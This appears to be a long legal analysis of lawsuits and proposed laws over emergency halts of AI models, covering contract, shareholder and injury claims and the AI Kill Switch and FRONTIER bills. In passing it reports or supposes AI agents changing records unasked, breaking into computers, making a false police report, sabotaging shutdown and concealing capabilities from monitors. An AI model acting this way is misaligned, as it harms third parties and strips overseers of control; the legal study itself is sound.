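### If a halt coerces no one

A developer might reply that it needs no public mandate because a halt coerces no one. It only stops supplying its own product, and its customers can buy another, whereas Massachusetts fined Jacobson, the army forced families from their homes, and New York told worshippers to stay away.

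Courts have good reason not to treat a company like a government. Jacobson had to obey the board or pay a fine, whereas a developer generally needs nobody's permission to stop offering a service it hasn't promised to provide. Someone using a free chatbot may have no legal complaint when it goes offline, even if the company's reasons are weak.

But in that situation the company doesn't need deference. Deference matters when a customer does have a claim, usually because the company promised to keep the service running and then didn't. If a judge excuses the company because it honestly feared a danger, the customer bears a loss that the contract may have placed on the company. The absence of coercion doesn't justify that result, since most people who break contracts coerce no one and courts still make them pay damages.

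The reply also assumes that customers can switch to another model in time. The hospital in the two-hour case learned of the halt only as it happened, and could not have found, tested and installed one before the next ambulance arrived. Its patients had not chosen the developer and may never have heard of it. They would have faced the same delay if a government official had ordered the shutdown.

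## Lawsuits over a halt, and over a failure to halt

After a halt, a developer could face suits from its customers, shareholders and people who never dealt with it, such as hospital patients. As of mid-November 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a developer's voluntary emergency halt, so anyone predicting how these suits would end has to rely on older law.

Suppose businesses use a developer's model to handle bookings and records. One Monday morning, engineers find that agents running on it have changed records nobody asked them to touch, including a clinic patient's list of drug allergies. They switch the model off for everyone. On Thursday morning they discover that the fault appears only when the model browses the web, but nobody considers restoring it with browsing disabled. The model stays off for six days, until Sunday morning.

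The developer loses $4 million in revenue and its customers lose $8 million. One customer, a firm that schedules hospital appointments, loses $900,000, but its contract caps compensation at $60,000. A halt this expensive can still be right. If the engineers reasonably saw a 10 percent chance of $200 million in harm, the expected harm was $20 million, well above the $12 million cost. Nine in ten such halts would still look unnecessary afterward.

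### The customer's suit

The scheduling firm has to show that the developer broke a promise. The developer will probably answer that its contract let it suspend the service. Amazon Web Services' 2025 customer agreement let it suspend a customer at once if the customer's use created a security risk, or might harm other customers' systems or expose someone to liability. Google Cloud's terms allowed suspension for suspected intrusions, for legal requirements, and for use that Google reasonably believed could harm its service, but required Google to lift the suspension once the cause had gone. Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend access if it reasonably believed there was a risk to its services or an attack on them, and disclaimed liability for the customer's losses. Companies revise these terms often, and large customers negotiate their own.

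Clauses like these mainly deal with dangerous customers and outside attackers. In the six-day case, the customer did nothing wrong, and the danger came from the model itself. The customer could argue that a clause about risks to the service doesn't cover risks the service creates. The developer could reply that a model that corrupts records endangers the service. A court might well agree, but judges often read unclear terms against the company that wrote them. A developer could avoid the argument by adding a clause that allows a halt when it reasonably believes its own model may cause serious harm.

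If the clause does apply, the words "reasonably believes" require more than an honest belief. The developer can meet that test for the period up to Thursday, because it had found altered records and didn't know the cause. After Thursday it had a safe way to restore most of the service and didn't consider it, so it probably broke the contract for the last three days.

The firm lost about $150,000 a day, or $450,000 over those three days, but it can collect no more than $60,000. It may get less, since many contracts exclude lost profits or offer only a credit against future bills. Suing for negligence instead probably wouldn't help, because courts rarely award damages for carelessness that costs a business money without injuring anyone or damaging property. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that lost trade after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

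If the halt was honest, the choice between strict and deferential review is worth at most $60,000 to this firm, which may be less than a lawsuit would cost. If every customer's cap were the same fraction of its loss, the developer would owe about $530,000 of the $8 million. Caps already give developers much of the protection they might seek from an immunity law.

Individual subscribers have even less reason to sue alone. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, it offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a subscription between June 9 and June 14, according to VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, which relied partly on Reddit posts. Some Americans reported receiving nothing. Europeans had more success because EU law gives consumers 14 days to cancel a digital service without giving a reason.

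Subscribers can combine small claims in a class action, and *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 2026) describes a proposed one over reduced access to Claude. Separately, a federal judge in California let subscribers proceed with claims for breach of contract and deceptive advertising over the usage that Anthropic had promised on its expensive plans. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*, he thought the company's disclosures were too far removed from its main sales pages to justify dismissing the case. These suits concern usage limits rather than safety, but they suggest that a developer may not be able to rely on a suspension clause if its sales page promises uninterrupted service.

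### How contract law limits the developer's discretion

American contracts carry an implied duty of good faith, which can limit how a company uses its powers under the contract. New York's highest court applied this duty in *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995). Brian Dalton's score on the SAT, a college entrance exam, rose by more than 400 points on his second attempt. The testing company suspected that someone else had taken the second exam for him, so it used its contractual power to withhold the score. Dalton sent evidence that he had been ill the first time and that witnesses had seen him at the second exam. The court held that the company had to consider this evidence in good faith, though it didn't have to investigate further. The court ordered the company to reconsider but didn't require it to release the score.

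If the scheduling firm had written to the developer on Thursday that its software never used browsing, a judge following *Dalton* would ask whether anyone there had considered the message. But an order to reconsider would help the firm only if it came before Sunday.

California courts give more weight to the contract's wording. In *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), a company that had sold rights in Tom Waits's early recordings complained that Warner wouldn't license them because Waits objected. The contract let Warner market the music or refrain from doing so, and an appeals court refused to use the implied duty to restrict that choice. Even a developer with a bad motive might defeat the firm's claim under the implied duty if the contract let it suspend service "at any time, for any reason".

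The leading English case is *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). Renford Braganza, the chief engineer on a BP tanker, disappeared at sea in 2009. His contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in BP's opinion, he had died through his own willful act. BP concluded that he had killed himself. The UK Supreme Court ruled for his widow by three votes to two. The majority held that BP had to consider the relevant matters, ignore irrelevant ones, and reach a conclusion that a reasonable decision-maker could reach. It found that BP had not looked for evidence strong enough to support something as improbable as suicide.

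This is close to the rationality test that English judges apply to public bodies. The halt itself would pass because the altered records were good evidence of danger. The last three days would probably fail because nobody considered the obvious alternative.

A business customer would get less help from *Braganza* than the widow in that case did, because the judges expected particular care from an employer and left open how far the same approach applies to commercial contracts. English courts also distinguish between a discretion, such as forming an opinion about danger, and an absolute right, such as ending a contract on 30 days' notice. A company can generally use an absolute right for selfish reasons. But if the customer had signed the developer's standard terms, English law might also require the $60,000 cap to be reasonable.

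### If safety was a pretext

Suppose instead that the developer had known about the browsing fault for months and plans to sell its own hospital-scheduling service. In the week when hospitals renew their contracts, an executive announces a newly discovered emergency. The developer has no reasonable belief to support the suspension, so it probably broke the contract from the first morning of the suspension. It is harder to say whether the cap still protects it.

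New York courts won't enforce a liability cap against intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence, but a breach motivated by self-interest isn't always intentional wrongdoing. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), a software supplier abandoned a contract that was losing it money. The contract's liability cap didn't apply to "willful acts". New York's highest court read those words to cover "truly culpable, harmful conduct", not a refusal to perform out of financial self-interest.

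California's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025). A sauce company accused its manufacturer of trying to take over its business with the grocery chain Trader Joe's. The court held that a contract can cap damages for conduct that only breaks the contract, but not for willful injury. To recover more than a cap allows, the scheduling firm would therefore need to prove a separate wrong, such as fraud in the emergency notice or deliberate interference with its hospital contracts.

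| What the firm can prove | Probable breach | Most it is likely to recover |
|---|---|---|
| The developer honestly feared harm and restored the model on Thursday | None, if the suspension clause covers faulty models | Nothing, or a credit |
| The developer acted honestly but left the model off until Sunday | The last three days | $60,000 |
| The developer used the fault to escape an unprofitable contract | All six days | $60,000, unless it also committed fraud or another separate wrong |
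| The developer used the fault to take the firm's hospital clients | All six days | $900,000, and possibly punitive damages |

The firm could recover fifteen times as much if it proved pretext, so it has a strong reason to allege it even when the evidence is thin. A developer that halts honestly therefore needs records from Monday morning, and the firm needs a way to see them.

### The shareholder's suit

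A shareholder might sue the executives for giving up $4 million in revenue. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the business judgment rule would usually defeat this claim. Judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross carelessness in gathering information. Otherwise the court upholds any decision with a rational business purpose, such as preventing lawsuits and loss of trust.

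Executives, rather than the board, would probably order an emergency halt. They owe the company duties similar to those of directors, but Delaware courts have settled less about how the business judgment presumption applies to them. A board can reduce this uncertainty by approving an emergency plan in advance and reviewing any halt within a day or two.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people whom the company affects. Delaware law protects the directors' decision if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. This makes it easier to defend a halt that protects the public at the company's expense. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty, not the customers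 and patients whose interests the directors must weigh.

A "social business judgment" standard, proposed in 2026, might similarly protect decisions that weigh harm to society as well as profit. It would add little to the protection directors already have against shareholders' claims, but would matter far more if it also applied to customers' claims. The business judgment rule governs what directors owe the company and its shareholders, and does not excuse the company for breaking a contract with a scheduling firm. Extending the protection to contracts would make customers pay for a safety decision that benefits everyone else.

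Directors face a different claim if they leave a dangerous model running. Under the *Caremark* line of Delaware cases, which began in 1996, they can owe the company damages if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting major risks, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders of the ice cream maker Blue Bell pursue such a claim after contaminated products killed three people. The company's managers had received warnings, but the board had no process for hearing about food safety. A court also let a claim over Boeing's 737 MAX crashes proceed past an early challenge, and the parties settled it for $237.5 million.

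In the six-day case, a *Caremark* suit would be plausible if staff had reported altered records for months and the directors had arranged never to hear about them. Directors who heard the warnings but judged them poorly would probably win. OpenAI's failure to pass on its May warnings before the Hugging Face attack looks more like a breakdown between teams than bad faith by its board, which already had a safety committee.

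Most successful *Caremark* claims involve laws the company had to obey, such as food or aviation rules. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to enter government networks. He was reluctant to treat a failure to manage a business risk like a decision to let the company break the law. Few statutes yet specify when an AI model is too dangerous to run, so a developer's directors are less likely to be held liable than Blue Bell's were.

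### The injured person's suit

A patient might miss an urgent scan because a halt shut down the hospital's scheduling service. She has no contract with the developer, so the cap doesn't bind her, but she would struggle to show that the developer owed her any duty to keep the model on. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant fell on dark stairs during New York City's 1977 blackout. The state's highest court held that the electricity company owed him no duty, because his landlord had bought the power for the stairs. The judges wanted to limit liability, even though a jury in another case had found the company grossly negligent in the same blackout.

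The patient is at least as far removed from the developer, with both the hospital and the scheduling firm between them. Courts in other states could decide differently, particularly if the developer had promised to warn hospitals directly and then did not.

The clinic patient whose allergy record the model changed has a better case if a doctor relied on the record and gave her the wrong drug. The developer's system helped cause that injury, and courts are much more willing to find a duty when a defendant causes harm than when it stops providing a benefit.

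Once there is a duty, courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances, including any sudden emergency. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation* (1941), a New York taxi driver jumped from his moving cab because an armed robber was inside. The cab ran onto the sidewalk and hit a mother and her two children. The judge dismissed the family's claim, reasoning that a frightened man with seconds to act doesn't have to choose as well as someone with time to think.

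The doctrine has limits that would matter to a developer:

- The danger must be sudden and unexpected. An AI company can foresee that a model will misbehave one day, so a court may expect it to have trained for that.
- Good conduct in an emergency doesn't excuse earlier carelessness. If poor testing let the fault through, the injured patient can sue over the testing.
- The leeway ends when the emergency does. By Thursday the engineers had time to compare their options.

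Some states, including Colorado, no longer give juries a separate instruction on sudden emergencies, because the ordinary negligence test already takes the circumstances into account. The same approach seems right for AI cases. A special instruction might lead a jury to excuse a developer's conduct over a whole week because the first hour was frightening.

The developer may also worry that a jury will treat the halt as an admission of fault, but Federal Rule of Evidence 407 largely prevents this. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use the measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The clinic patient's lawyer therefore couldn't use the noon shutdown, or the later decision to disable browsing, to argue to a federal jury that the developer must have known the model was dangerous. Without this rule, a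 company might hesitate to fix a danger because someone already injured could use the fix as evidence against it.

Rule 407 has limits. The patient can still use the halt for another purpose, such as proving that the developer could have switched off browsing earlier, if the developer denies it. Many federal courts also admit a company's investigation of what went wrong, because finding a cause isn't a repair. Some admit measures that a government forced on the company, since a company needs no encouragement to obey an order. On that view, Anthropic's compliance with the Fable 5 order might get less protection than a voluntary halt.

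State courts have their own rules, and California's similar rule doesn't apply when someone sues a manufacturer over a defective product without alleging carelessness. Judges might therefore exclude evidence of a California developer's halt from one trial and admit it in another.

### The suit to stop five companies

On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The four nonprofits asked the court to impose limits that the developers had not imposed themselves. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want an order barring each company from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best one on the day they sued. The order would also bar the companies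 from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable models. On that wording, customers could keep using existing models.

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on a little-known website that reviewed the complaint, lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

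- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that could get out of their developers' control

The complaint also calls the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares, such as health and safety. The groups point to agents that attacked government websites, entered a database without permission and made a false report to Philadelphia police.

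The groups must first show that they can sue, because this statute requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. They claim that the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This argument is stronger in California than in many other places. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association could sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent working hours responding to a policy that threatened the association's mission, though time spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

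The practices on the list also differ in how easily a judge could find them unlawful. Laws already forbid breaking into computers, but they may be difficult to apply to a company whose agent acted against its instructions. No general law bans developing superintelligence, so the groups will probably have to challenge that practice through the nuisance claim or ask the judge to treat it as unfair.

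Much of the complaint consists of the executives' own warnings. It quotes Sam Altman predicting in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes very badly. These statements make it hard for the companies to claim that they never foresaw a catastrophe. They are weaker evidence against a particular new model, because both men were talking about AI in general. Using them in court may also lead company lawyers to advise executives to keep quiet, because Rule 407 protects a company that fixes a danger after an injury, but nothing comparable protects an executive who warns of one beforehand.

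Meta declined to comment and the other defendants did not immediately respond to reporters, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant.

In an earlier case, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. On September 28 he asked a Highlands County court for a further order, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that the order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that state policies should cover the whole industry rather than one company.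 By mid-November the judge had not decided the request.

OpenAI began its general pause three days before Uthmeier filed and resumed reinforcement learning three days after. It had added safeguards, so it may have kept its word. But the timing shows why a judge might not accept a voluntary pause as a substitute for an order, since the company alone decided when it had met its own condition.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. The states also want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models follow human values. A judge would struggle to enforce that condition because there is no agreed test for whether a model follows human values.

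### The suit against slowing down

Some of the same companies also face a suit that accuses them of slowing down. On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California (Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development after Amodei published his essay on pacing on September 12, and that this broke antitrust law by reducing the value of paid subscriptions. By late October, SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other companies and invoke arbitration, which the users opposed (Koenig (2026), *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 16 in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*.

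A developer that halts its own model on its own judgment doesn't face this suit, because the antitrust rule requires an agreement between companies. Rivals who discover the same flaw and agree to switch off together could face it, even if they acted in good faith. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that cheap engineering endangered the public, but the Court wouldn't accept an argument that competition itself was dangerous. Companies would be safer if they shared the technical facts and then each decided separately whether to halt. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover some safety discussions, whereas Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for one.

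In theory, both suits could succeed. One judge could forbid the companies from agreeing on a slower pace, and another could order each of them to stop.

### Whether continuing deserves the same deference

One can reasonably argue that courts should treat a halt and a failure to halt alike. The same engineers make both decisions from the same logs, and either can be wrong. In the 1984 potato case, Judge Friendly saw no reason to judge an exchange more strictly for waiting than for acting. If courts protected only halts, a nervous executive would switch off a hospital's model over a weak warning, and some patients would suffer.

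But the developer's incentives differ. In the six-day case, halting prevented an expected $20 million in harm at a total cost of $12 million. Suppose the developer expected victims to recover only a sixth of their losses, because many would never learn what had caused them. It would then expect to pay about $3.3 million if it kept the model running and to lose $4 million in revenue if it stopped, so a purely selfish developer would continue. A judge should therefore be more suspicious of a decision to continue than of a decision to halt, unless the developer had an unusual reason to want the halt.

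The people who bear the risk also differ. The scheduling firm agreed to a contract with a suspension clause and could have paid for a backup. The clinic patient agreed to nothing, and the bank or government agency that a runaway agent breaks into may have no connection with the developer. The law already reflects some of this difference. *Strauss* makes it hard for strangers to sue over an interrupted service, while ordinary negligence law lets them sue over an injury the model causes.

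The time available to decide matters at least as much. Engineers who keep a hospital's model running for an hour while they check an alarm are deciding under pressure, and a reviewer should give them similar latitude to engineers who stop it at once. Keeping it running is sometimes the safer choice. A company that leaves a known fault in place for three months has had time to test it, consult outsiders and restrict the model, so its decision should have to meet the standard of ordinary care.

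Most of what the San Francisco plaintiffs attack falls into the slower category, because companies spend months planning and training a new model. Even so, a judge could refuse the freeze without deferring to the companies. The plaintiffs want limits on five developers' future models, including models nobody has designed, and a judge may think legislators should decide whether to impose such limits. A refusal on that ground would leave the clinic patient free to sue over a model whose faults its developer had known about for months.

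## The AI Kill Switch Act and other plans for legal review

On July 23, 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary order a developer to restrict or halt a dangerous AI model. Both bills would give the government a clearer legal basis than it had for the Fable 5 order and let the developer challenge an order. But they would do little to help a hospital that loses access to its model, and they would not settle how a court should treat a developer that halts a model voluntarily.

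Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The rival FRONTIER Act has more safeguards but delays court review for longer.

### Which companies and incidents the Kill Switch Act covers

The bill before the U.S. Congress would cover a company only if it offers others an AI system, or a product containing one, that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The company must also have had revenue of at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would work out the detailed rules on coverage.

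If officials read the revenue test literally and counted revenue model by model, the law would not cover the newest and least understood systems for months. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release, for example, so the model had earned nothing the year before. The sponsors probably meant revenue from all of a company's advanced models, and the department could clarify that by rule.

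Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down completely. The department would also have to consider, but would not have to require, milder measures such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. If it required none of these, a developer might have no way to stop its agents while keeping the model available to answer a hospital's questions.

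The department could issue an emergency order after any of these incidents:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by defying instructions in a high-stakes setting.

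The department could act only after an incident had occurred, not on a forecast of one. But only the item about deaths and damage requires any harm. If an agent changed a clinic patient's allergy record without being asked, the first such change would probably qualify as an incident.

An order must also be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This ties the measure to the danger but doesn't mention the harm the measure would do. CISA would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, but the bill doesn't repeat that duty for individual orders.

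### One order from start to finish

Suppose the Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, as the bill requires, and orders a developer to halt a model at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027. The developer must preserve the model and its activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has done so. CISA then checks compliance by audit or inspection.

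The developer has until noon on Wednesday, March 3, to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the model stays off in the meantime. If the developer files at the last moment, the Secretary has until March 8 to decide. If the Secretary hasn't decided by then, the bill treats the request as refused. The developer can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, until April 30, which is 60 days from the order rather than from the refusal.

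The bill doesn't appear to require the developer to ask for reconsideration before going to court. Federal courts generally won't review an order while the same company is asking the agency to reconsider it, so a developer with a good case might skip reconsideration and immediately ask the court for a stay. The bill rules out an automatic stay during reconsideration, but it doesn't remove the court's ordinary power to grant a stay.

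The bill doesn't set a standard of review. The court would probably apply the Administrative Procedure Act's test for arbitrary action, because the bill has no exemption like the one for export orders. A developer would be better off on this point than Anthropic was in June. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to give the developer written reasons. The Secretary must report to Congress on each order, but with no fixed deadline.

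A company that broke the general rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that violated the emergency provisions up to $20 million. In both cases the department would first have to offer a hearing. A company just over the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would quickly ruin it. The department would have to consider good-faith efforts to comply. A developer that obeyed a mistaken order would get no compensation.

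The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. If engineers repair the fault on March 10, the time to seek reconsideration has already passed, and a court would normally judge the order on what the Secretary knew when issuing it. The developer can still ask the department to lift the order, but the bill gives officials no deadline for answering.

The hospital would have even less recourse. It should receive a notice explaining how the order might affect it, but only the developer can ask for reconsideration or petition the appeals court. If the hospital sued separately, a judge might conclude that Congress did not intend customers to challenge such orders.

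### Testing the bill on three cases

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) claims that the bill addresses both the Hugging Face attack and the problem with Fable 5, but both claims are doubtful.

The bill excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, or "other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in such a test. The attack also involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), while the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to others. Lieu could reply that the agents left the test when they broke into another company's computers, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define structured testing, and a developer's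 lawyers would rely on that omission.

Some exemption makes sense, because good testers try to provoke a model into hiding its abilities or resisting shutdown, and companies might test less if provoking that behavior could trigger a federal order. The sponsors could protect such testing by exempting only conduct that stays inside the test environment.

The Kill Switch Act would be hard to apply to Fable 5 because the model did what its users asked, nobody had died, and the government had announced no large losses. Officials could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but then almost any successful jailbreak would justify an order. If a court rejected that argument, the Commerce Department could still use export controls, because the Act would leave the department's other powers in place.

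Whether the two-hour case of the copied passwords would qualify depends on its cause, which the analyst couldn't determine. If an intruder was directing the agents, the event probably wouldn't qualify until the damage was enormous. The Secretary would therefore have to determine the cause. The developer can halt the model without knowing it, so its own decision would remain the main protection in the first few hours.

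That supports one criticism in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said it was "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to stop an intrusion immediately. He thought officials were more likely to misuse the power, a reasonable concern given the lack of an expiry date. He also feared that companies would meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety. This is less persuasive as an objection to requiring an off switch, because a company can exceed the minimum by also building the milder measures.

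### If the developer halts the model itself

The Kill Switch Act wouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits over a voluntary halt or give anyone a new way to review one. It could still delay halts, because courts often excuse a company from a contract when a government order it did not cause prevents it from performing. A developer worried about claims from customers might call the department and wait for an order instead of halting the model at once. Three officials would have to confer before issuing the order, and AI agents could still have access to a bank's passwords during that time.

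CISA would also have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down. These standards could help either side in a lawsuit over whether a company had acted with care, as could the advice that O'Brien and colleagues gave developers in 2023. The standards would carry more weight than that advice because they would come from a government agency.

A customer who suspected a pretext would get less help. The duty to preserve records begins only when the government issues an order, and the bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. The customer could still demand the developer's own copies in a lawsuit, if the developer had kept them.

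The bill has no exception for the military, so it might also conflict with President Trump's June memorandum against suppliers' off switches in national security systems. If a copy of Claude installed at the Pentagon counted as Anthropic's technology, the bill would require a switch that the memorandum forbids. A statute would prevail over the memorandum, but Congress would do better to specify which copies the bill covers.

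### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce. It would cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and would apply to internal use as well as public release. The Secretary could act before any harm occurred if they found an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

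The order could come in two stages. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. To keep the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding.

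The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would have 30 more days to hold it and decide. The department would have to disclose the information it had relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the imminent risk had passed. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift an order.

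These safeguards are much better than the Kill Switch Act's, but a developer would have to wait to go before a judge. With one exception, no court could review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A district court in Washington could then strike down the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The Fable 5 controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill the whole episode could have ended before a court could examine it.

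It is also unclear whether Anthropic's main defense of Fable 5 would work under the bill. For weapons, including cyberweapons, the bill covers only assistance that is "not publicly available", which would help a developer whose rivals already offered the same assistance. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A government lawyer would argue that Congress had therefore ruled out sources like GPT-5.5.

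According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would block another export order issued on those grounds, though officials might cite different ones. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

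The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a licensed private reviewer of their safety measures. A reviewer that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The bill gives reviewers broad immunity from claims for losses when a catastrophic risk materializes, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Taken literally, this protects a reviewer that misses a danger but not one whose false alarm leads to a needless halt. The threat of losing their licenses would push reviewers to report dangers, but Congress could remove the imbalance by protecting honest warnings too.

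### Proposals after Fable 5

Outside Congress, two think tanks published plans in response to the Fable 5 shutdown. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) calls for public criteria that define which capabilities trigger a review and how serious a flaw must be to count as an emergency. Officials would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a widely used model, and would have to send that finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would make the technical finding, and a separate office would enforce it.

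These rules would have forced Commerce to explain the danger of the Fable 5 jailbreak. But requiring ongoing harm is too strict for an emergency power, because officials couldn't act on a serious flaw before an attacker had used it. The plan also recognizes that companies may stop sharing what they know with government testers if their disclosures can lead to a shutdown.

Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, proposes a process based on how software companies already handle security flaws. The government would confidentially notify the developer of the problem in writing and set a deadline for fixing it. If the fix failed, officials could restrict the dangerous capability or limit access before considering a full shutdown, and the developer could appeal. The government would first have to show that open or foreign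 models didn't already offer the same capability.

This would have suited Fable 5, since Anthropic later trained a filter against the jailbreak, but it wouldn't suit agents that already hold stolen passwords. Maldonado allows for faster action when there is a credible risk of catastrophe, but much then depends on who decides whether the risk is credible. She notes that British lawmakers said hospitals had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, yet the appeal she proposes, like the others, is designed for the developer.

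| | Trigger | Expiry | Developer's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident has occurred | None | Reconsideration, or the D.C. Circuit |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | A hearing, then a court after a final order |
| Atlantic Council | Broad, ongoing harm | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | An appeal |
| Maldonado | A failed repair, or a credible risk of catastrophe | No fixed period | An appeal |

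### What an expiry date can do

If officials do nothing, the model stays off under the Kill Switch Act, but under the FRONTIER Act their power to keep it off expires after 45 days. An expiry date also limits how long the government can hold out for unrelated concessions, which is why the Atlantic Council plan warns against letting an order become "an open-ended bargaining chip".

However, none of the proposed periods would have shortened the Fable 5 shutdown, and a hospital can't wait a month for its model. Orders that expired after two or three days would help the hospital more, but they might lapse before anyone knew why the agents had misbehaved. In the first weeks, the duty to lift an order once its conditions are met offers better protection than an expiry date.

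Renewal is harder to design than the first deadline. The FRONTIER Act requires a new finding based on current facts, so a Secretary could repeatedly rely on the same unrepaired flaw. The Atlantic Council plan requires new evidence, which would prevent lazy renewals but might end the halt on a model that was still dangerous because nobody had learned anything more about it.

Also, when an order expires, the developer is allowed to restart the model but not required to. It could keep the model off out of caution, or because it no longer wanted the hospital's business, without breaking a rule in any of these plans.

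### The European Commission's power

The EU already has a power of this kind. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious and substantiated systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

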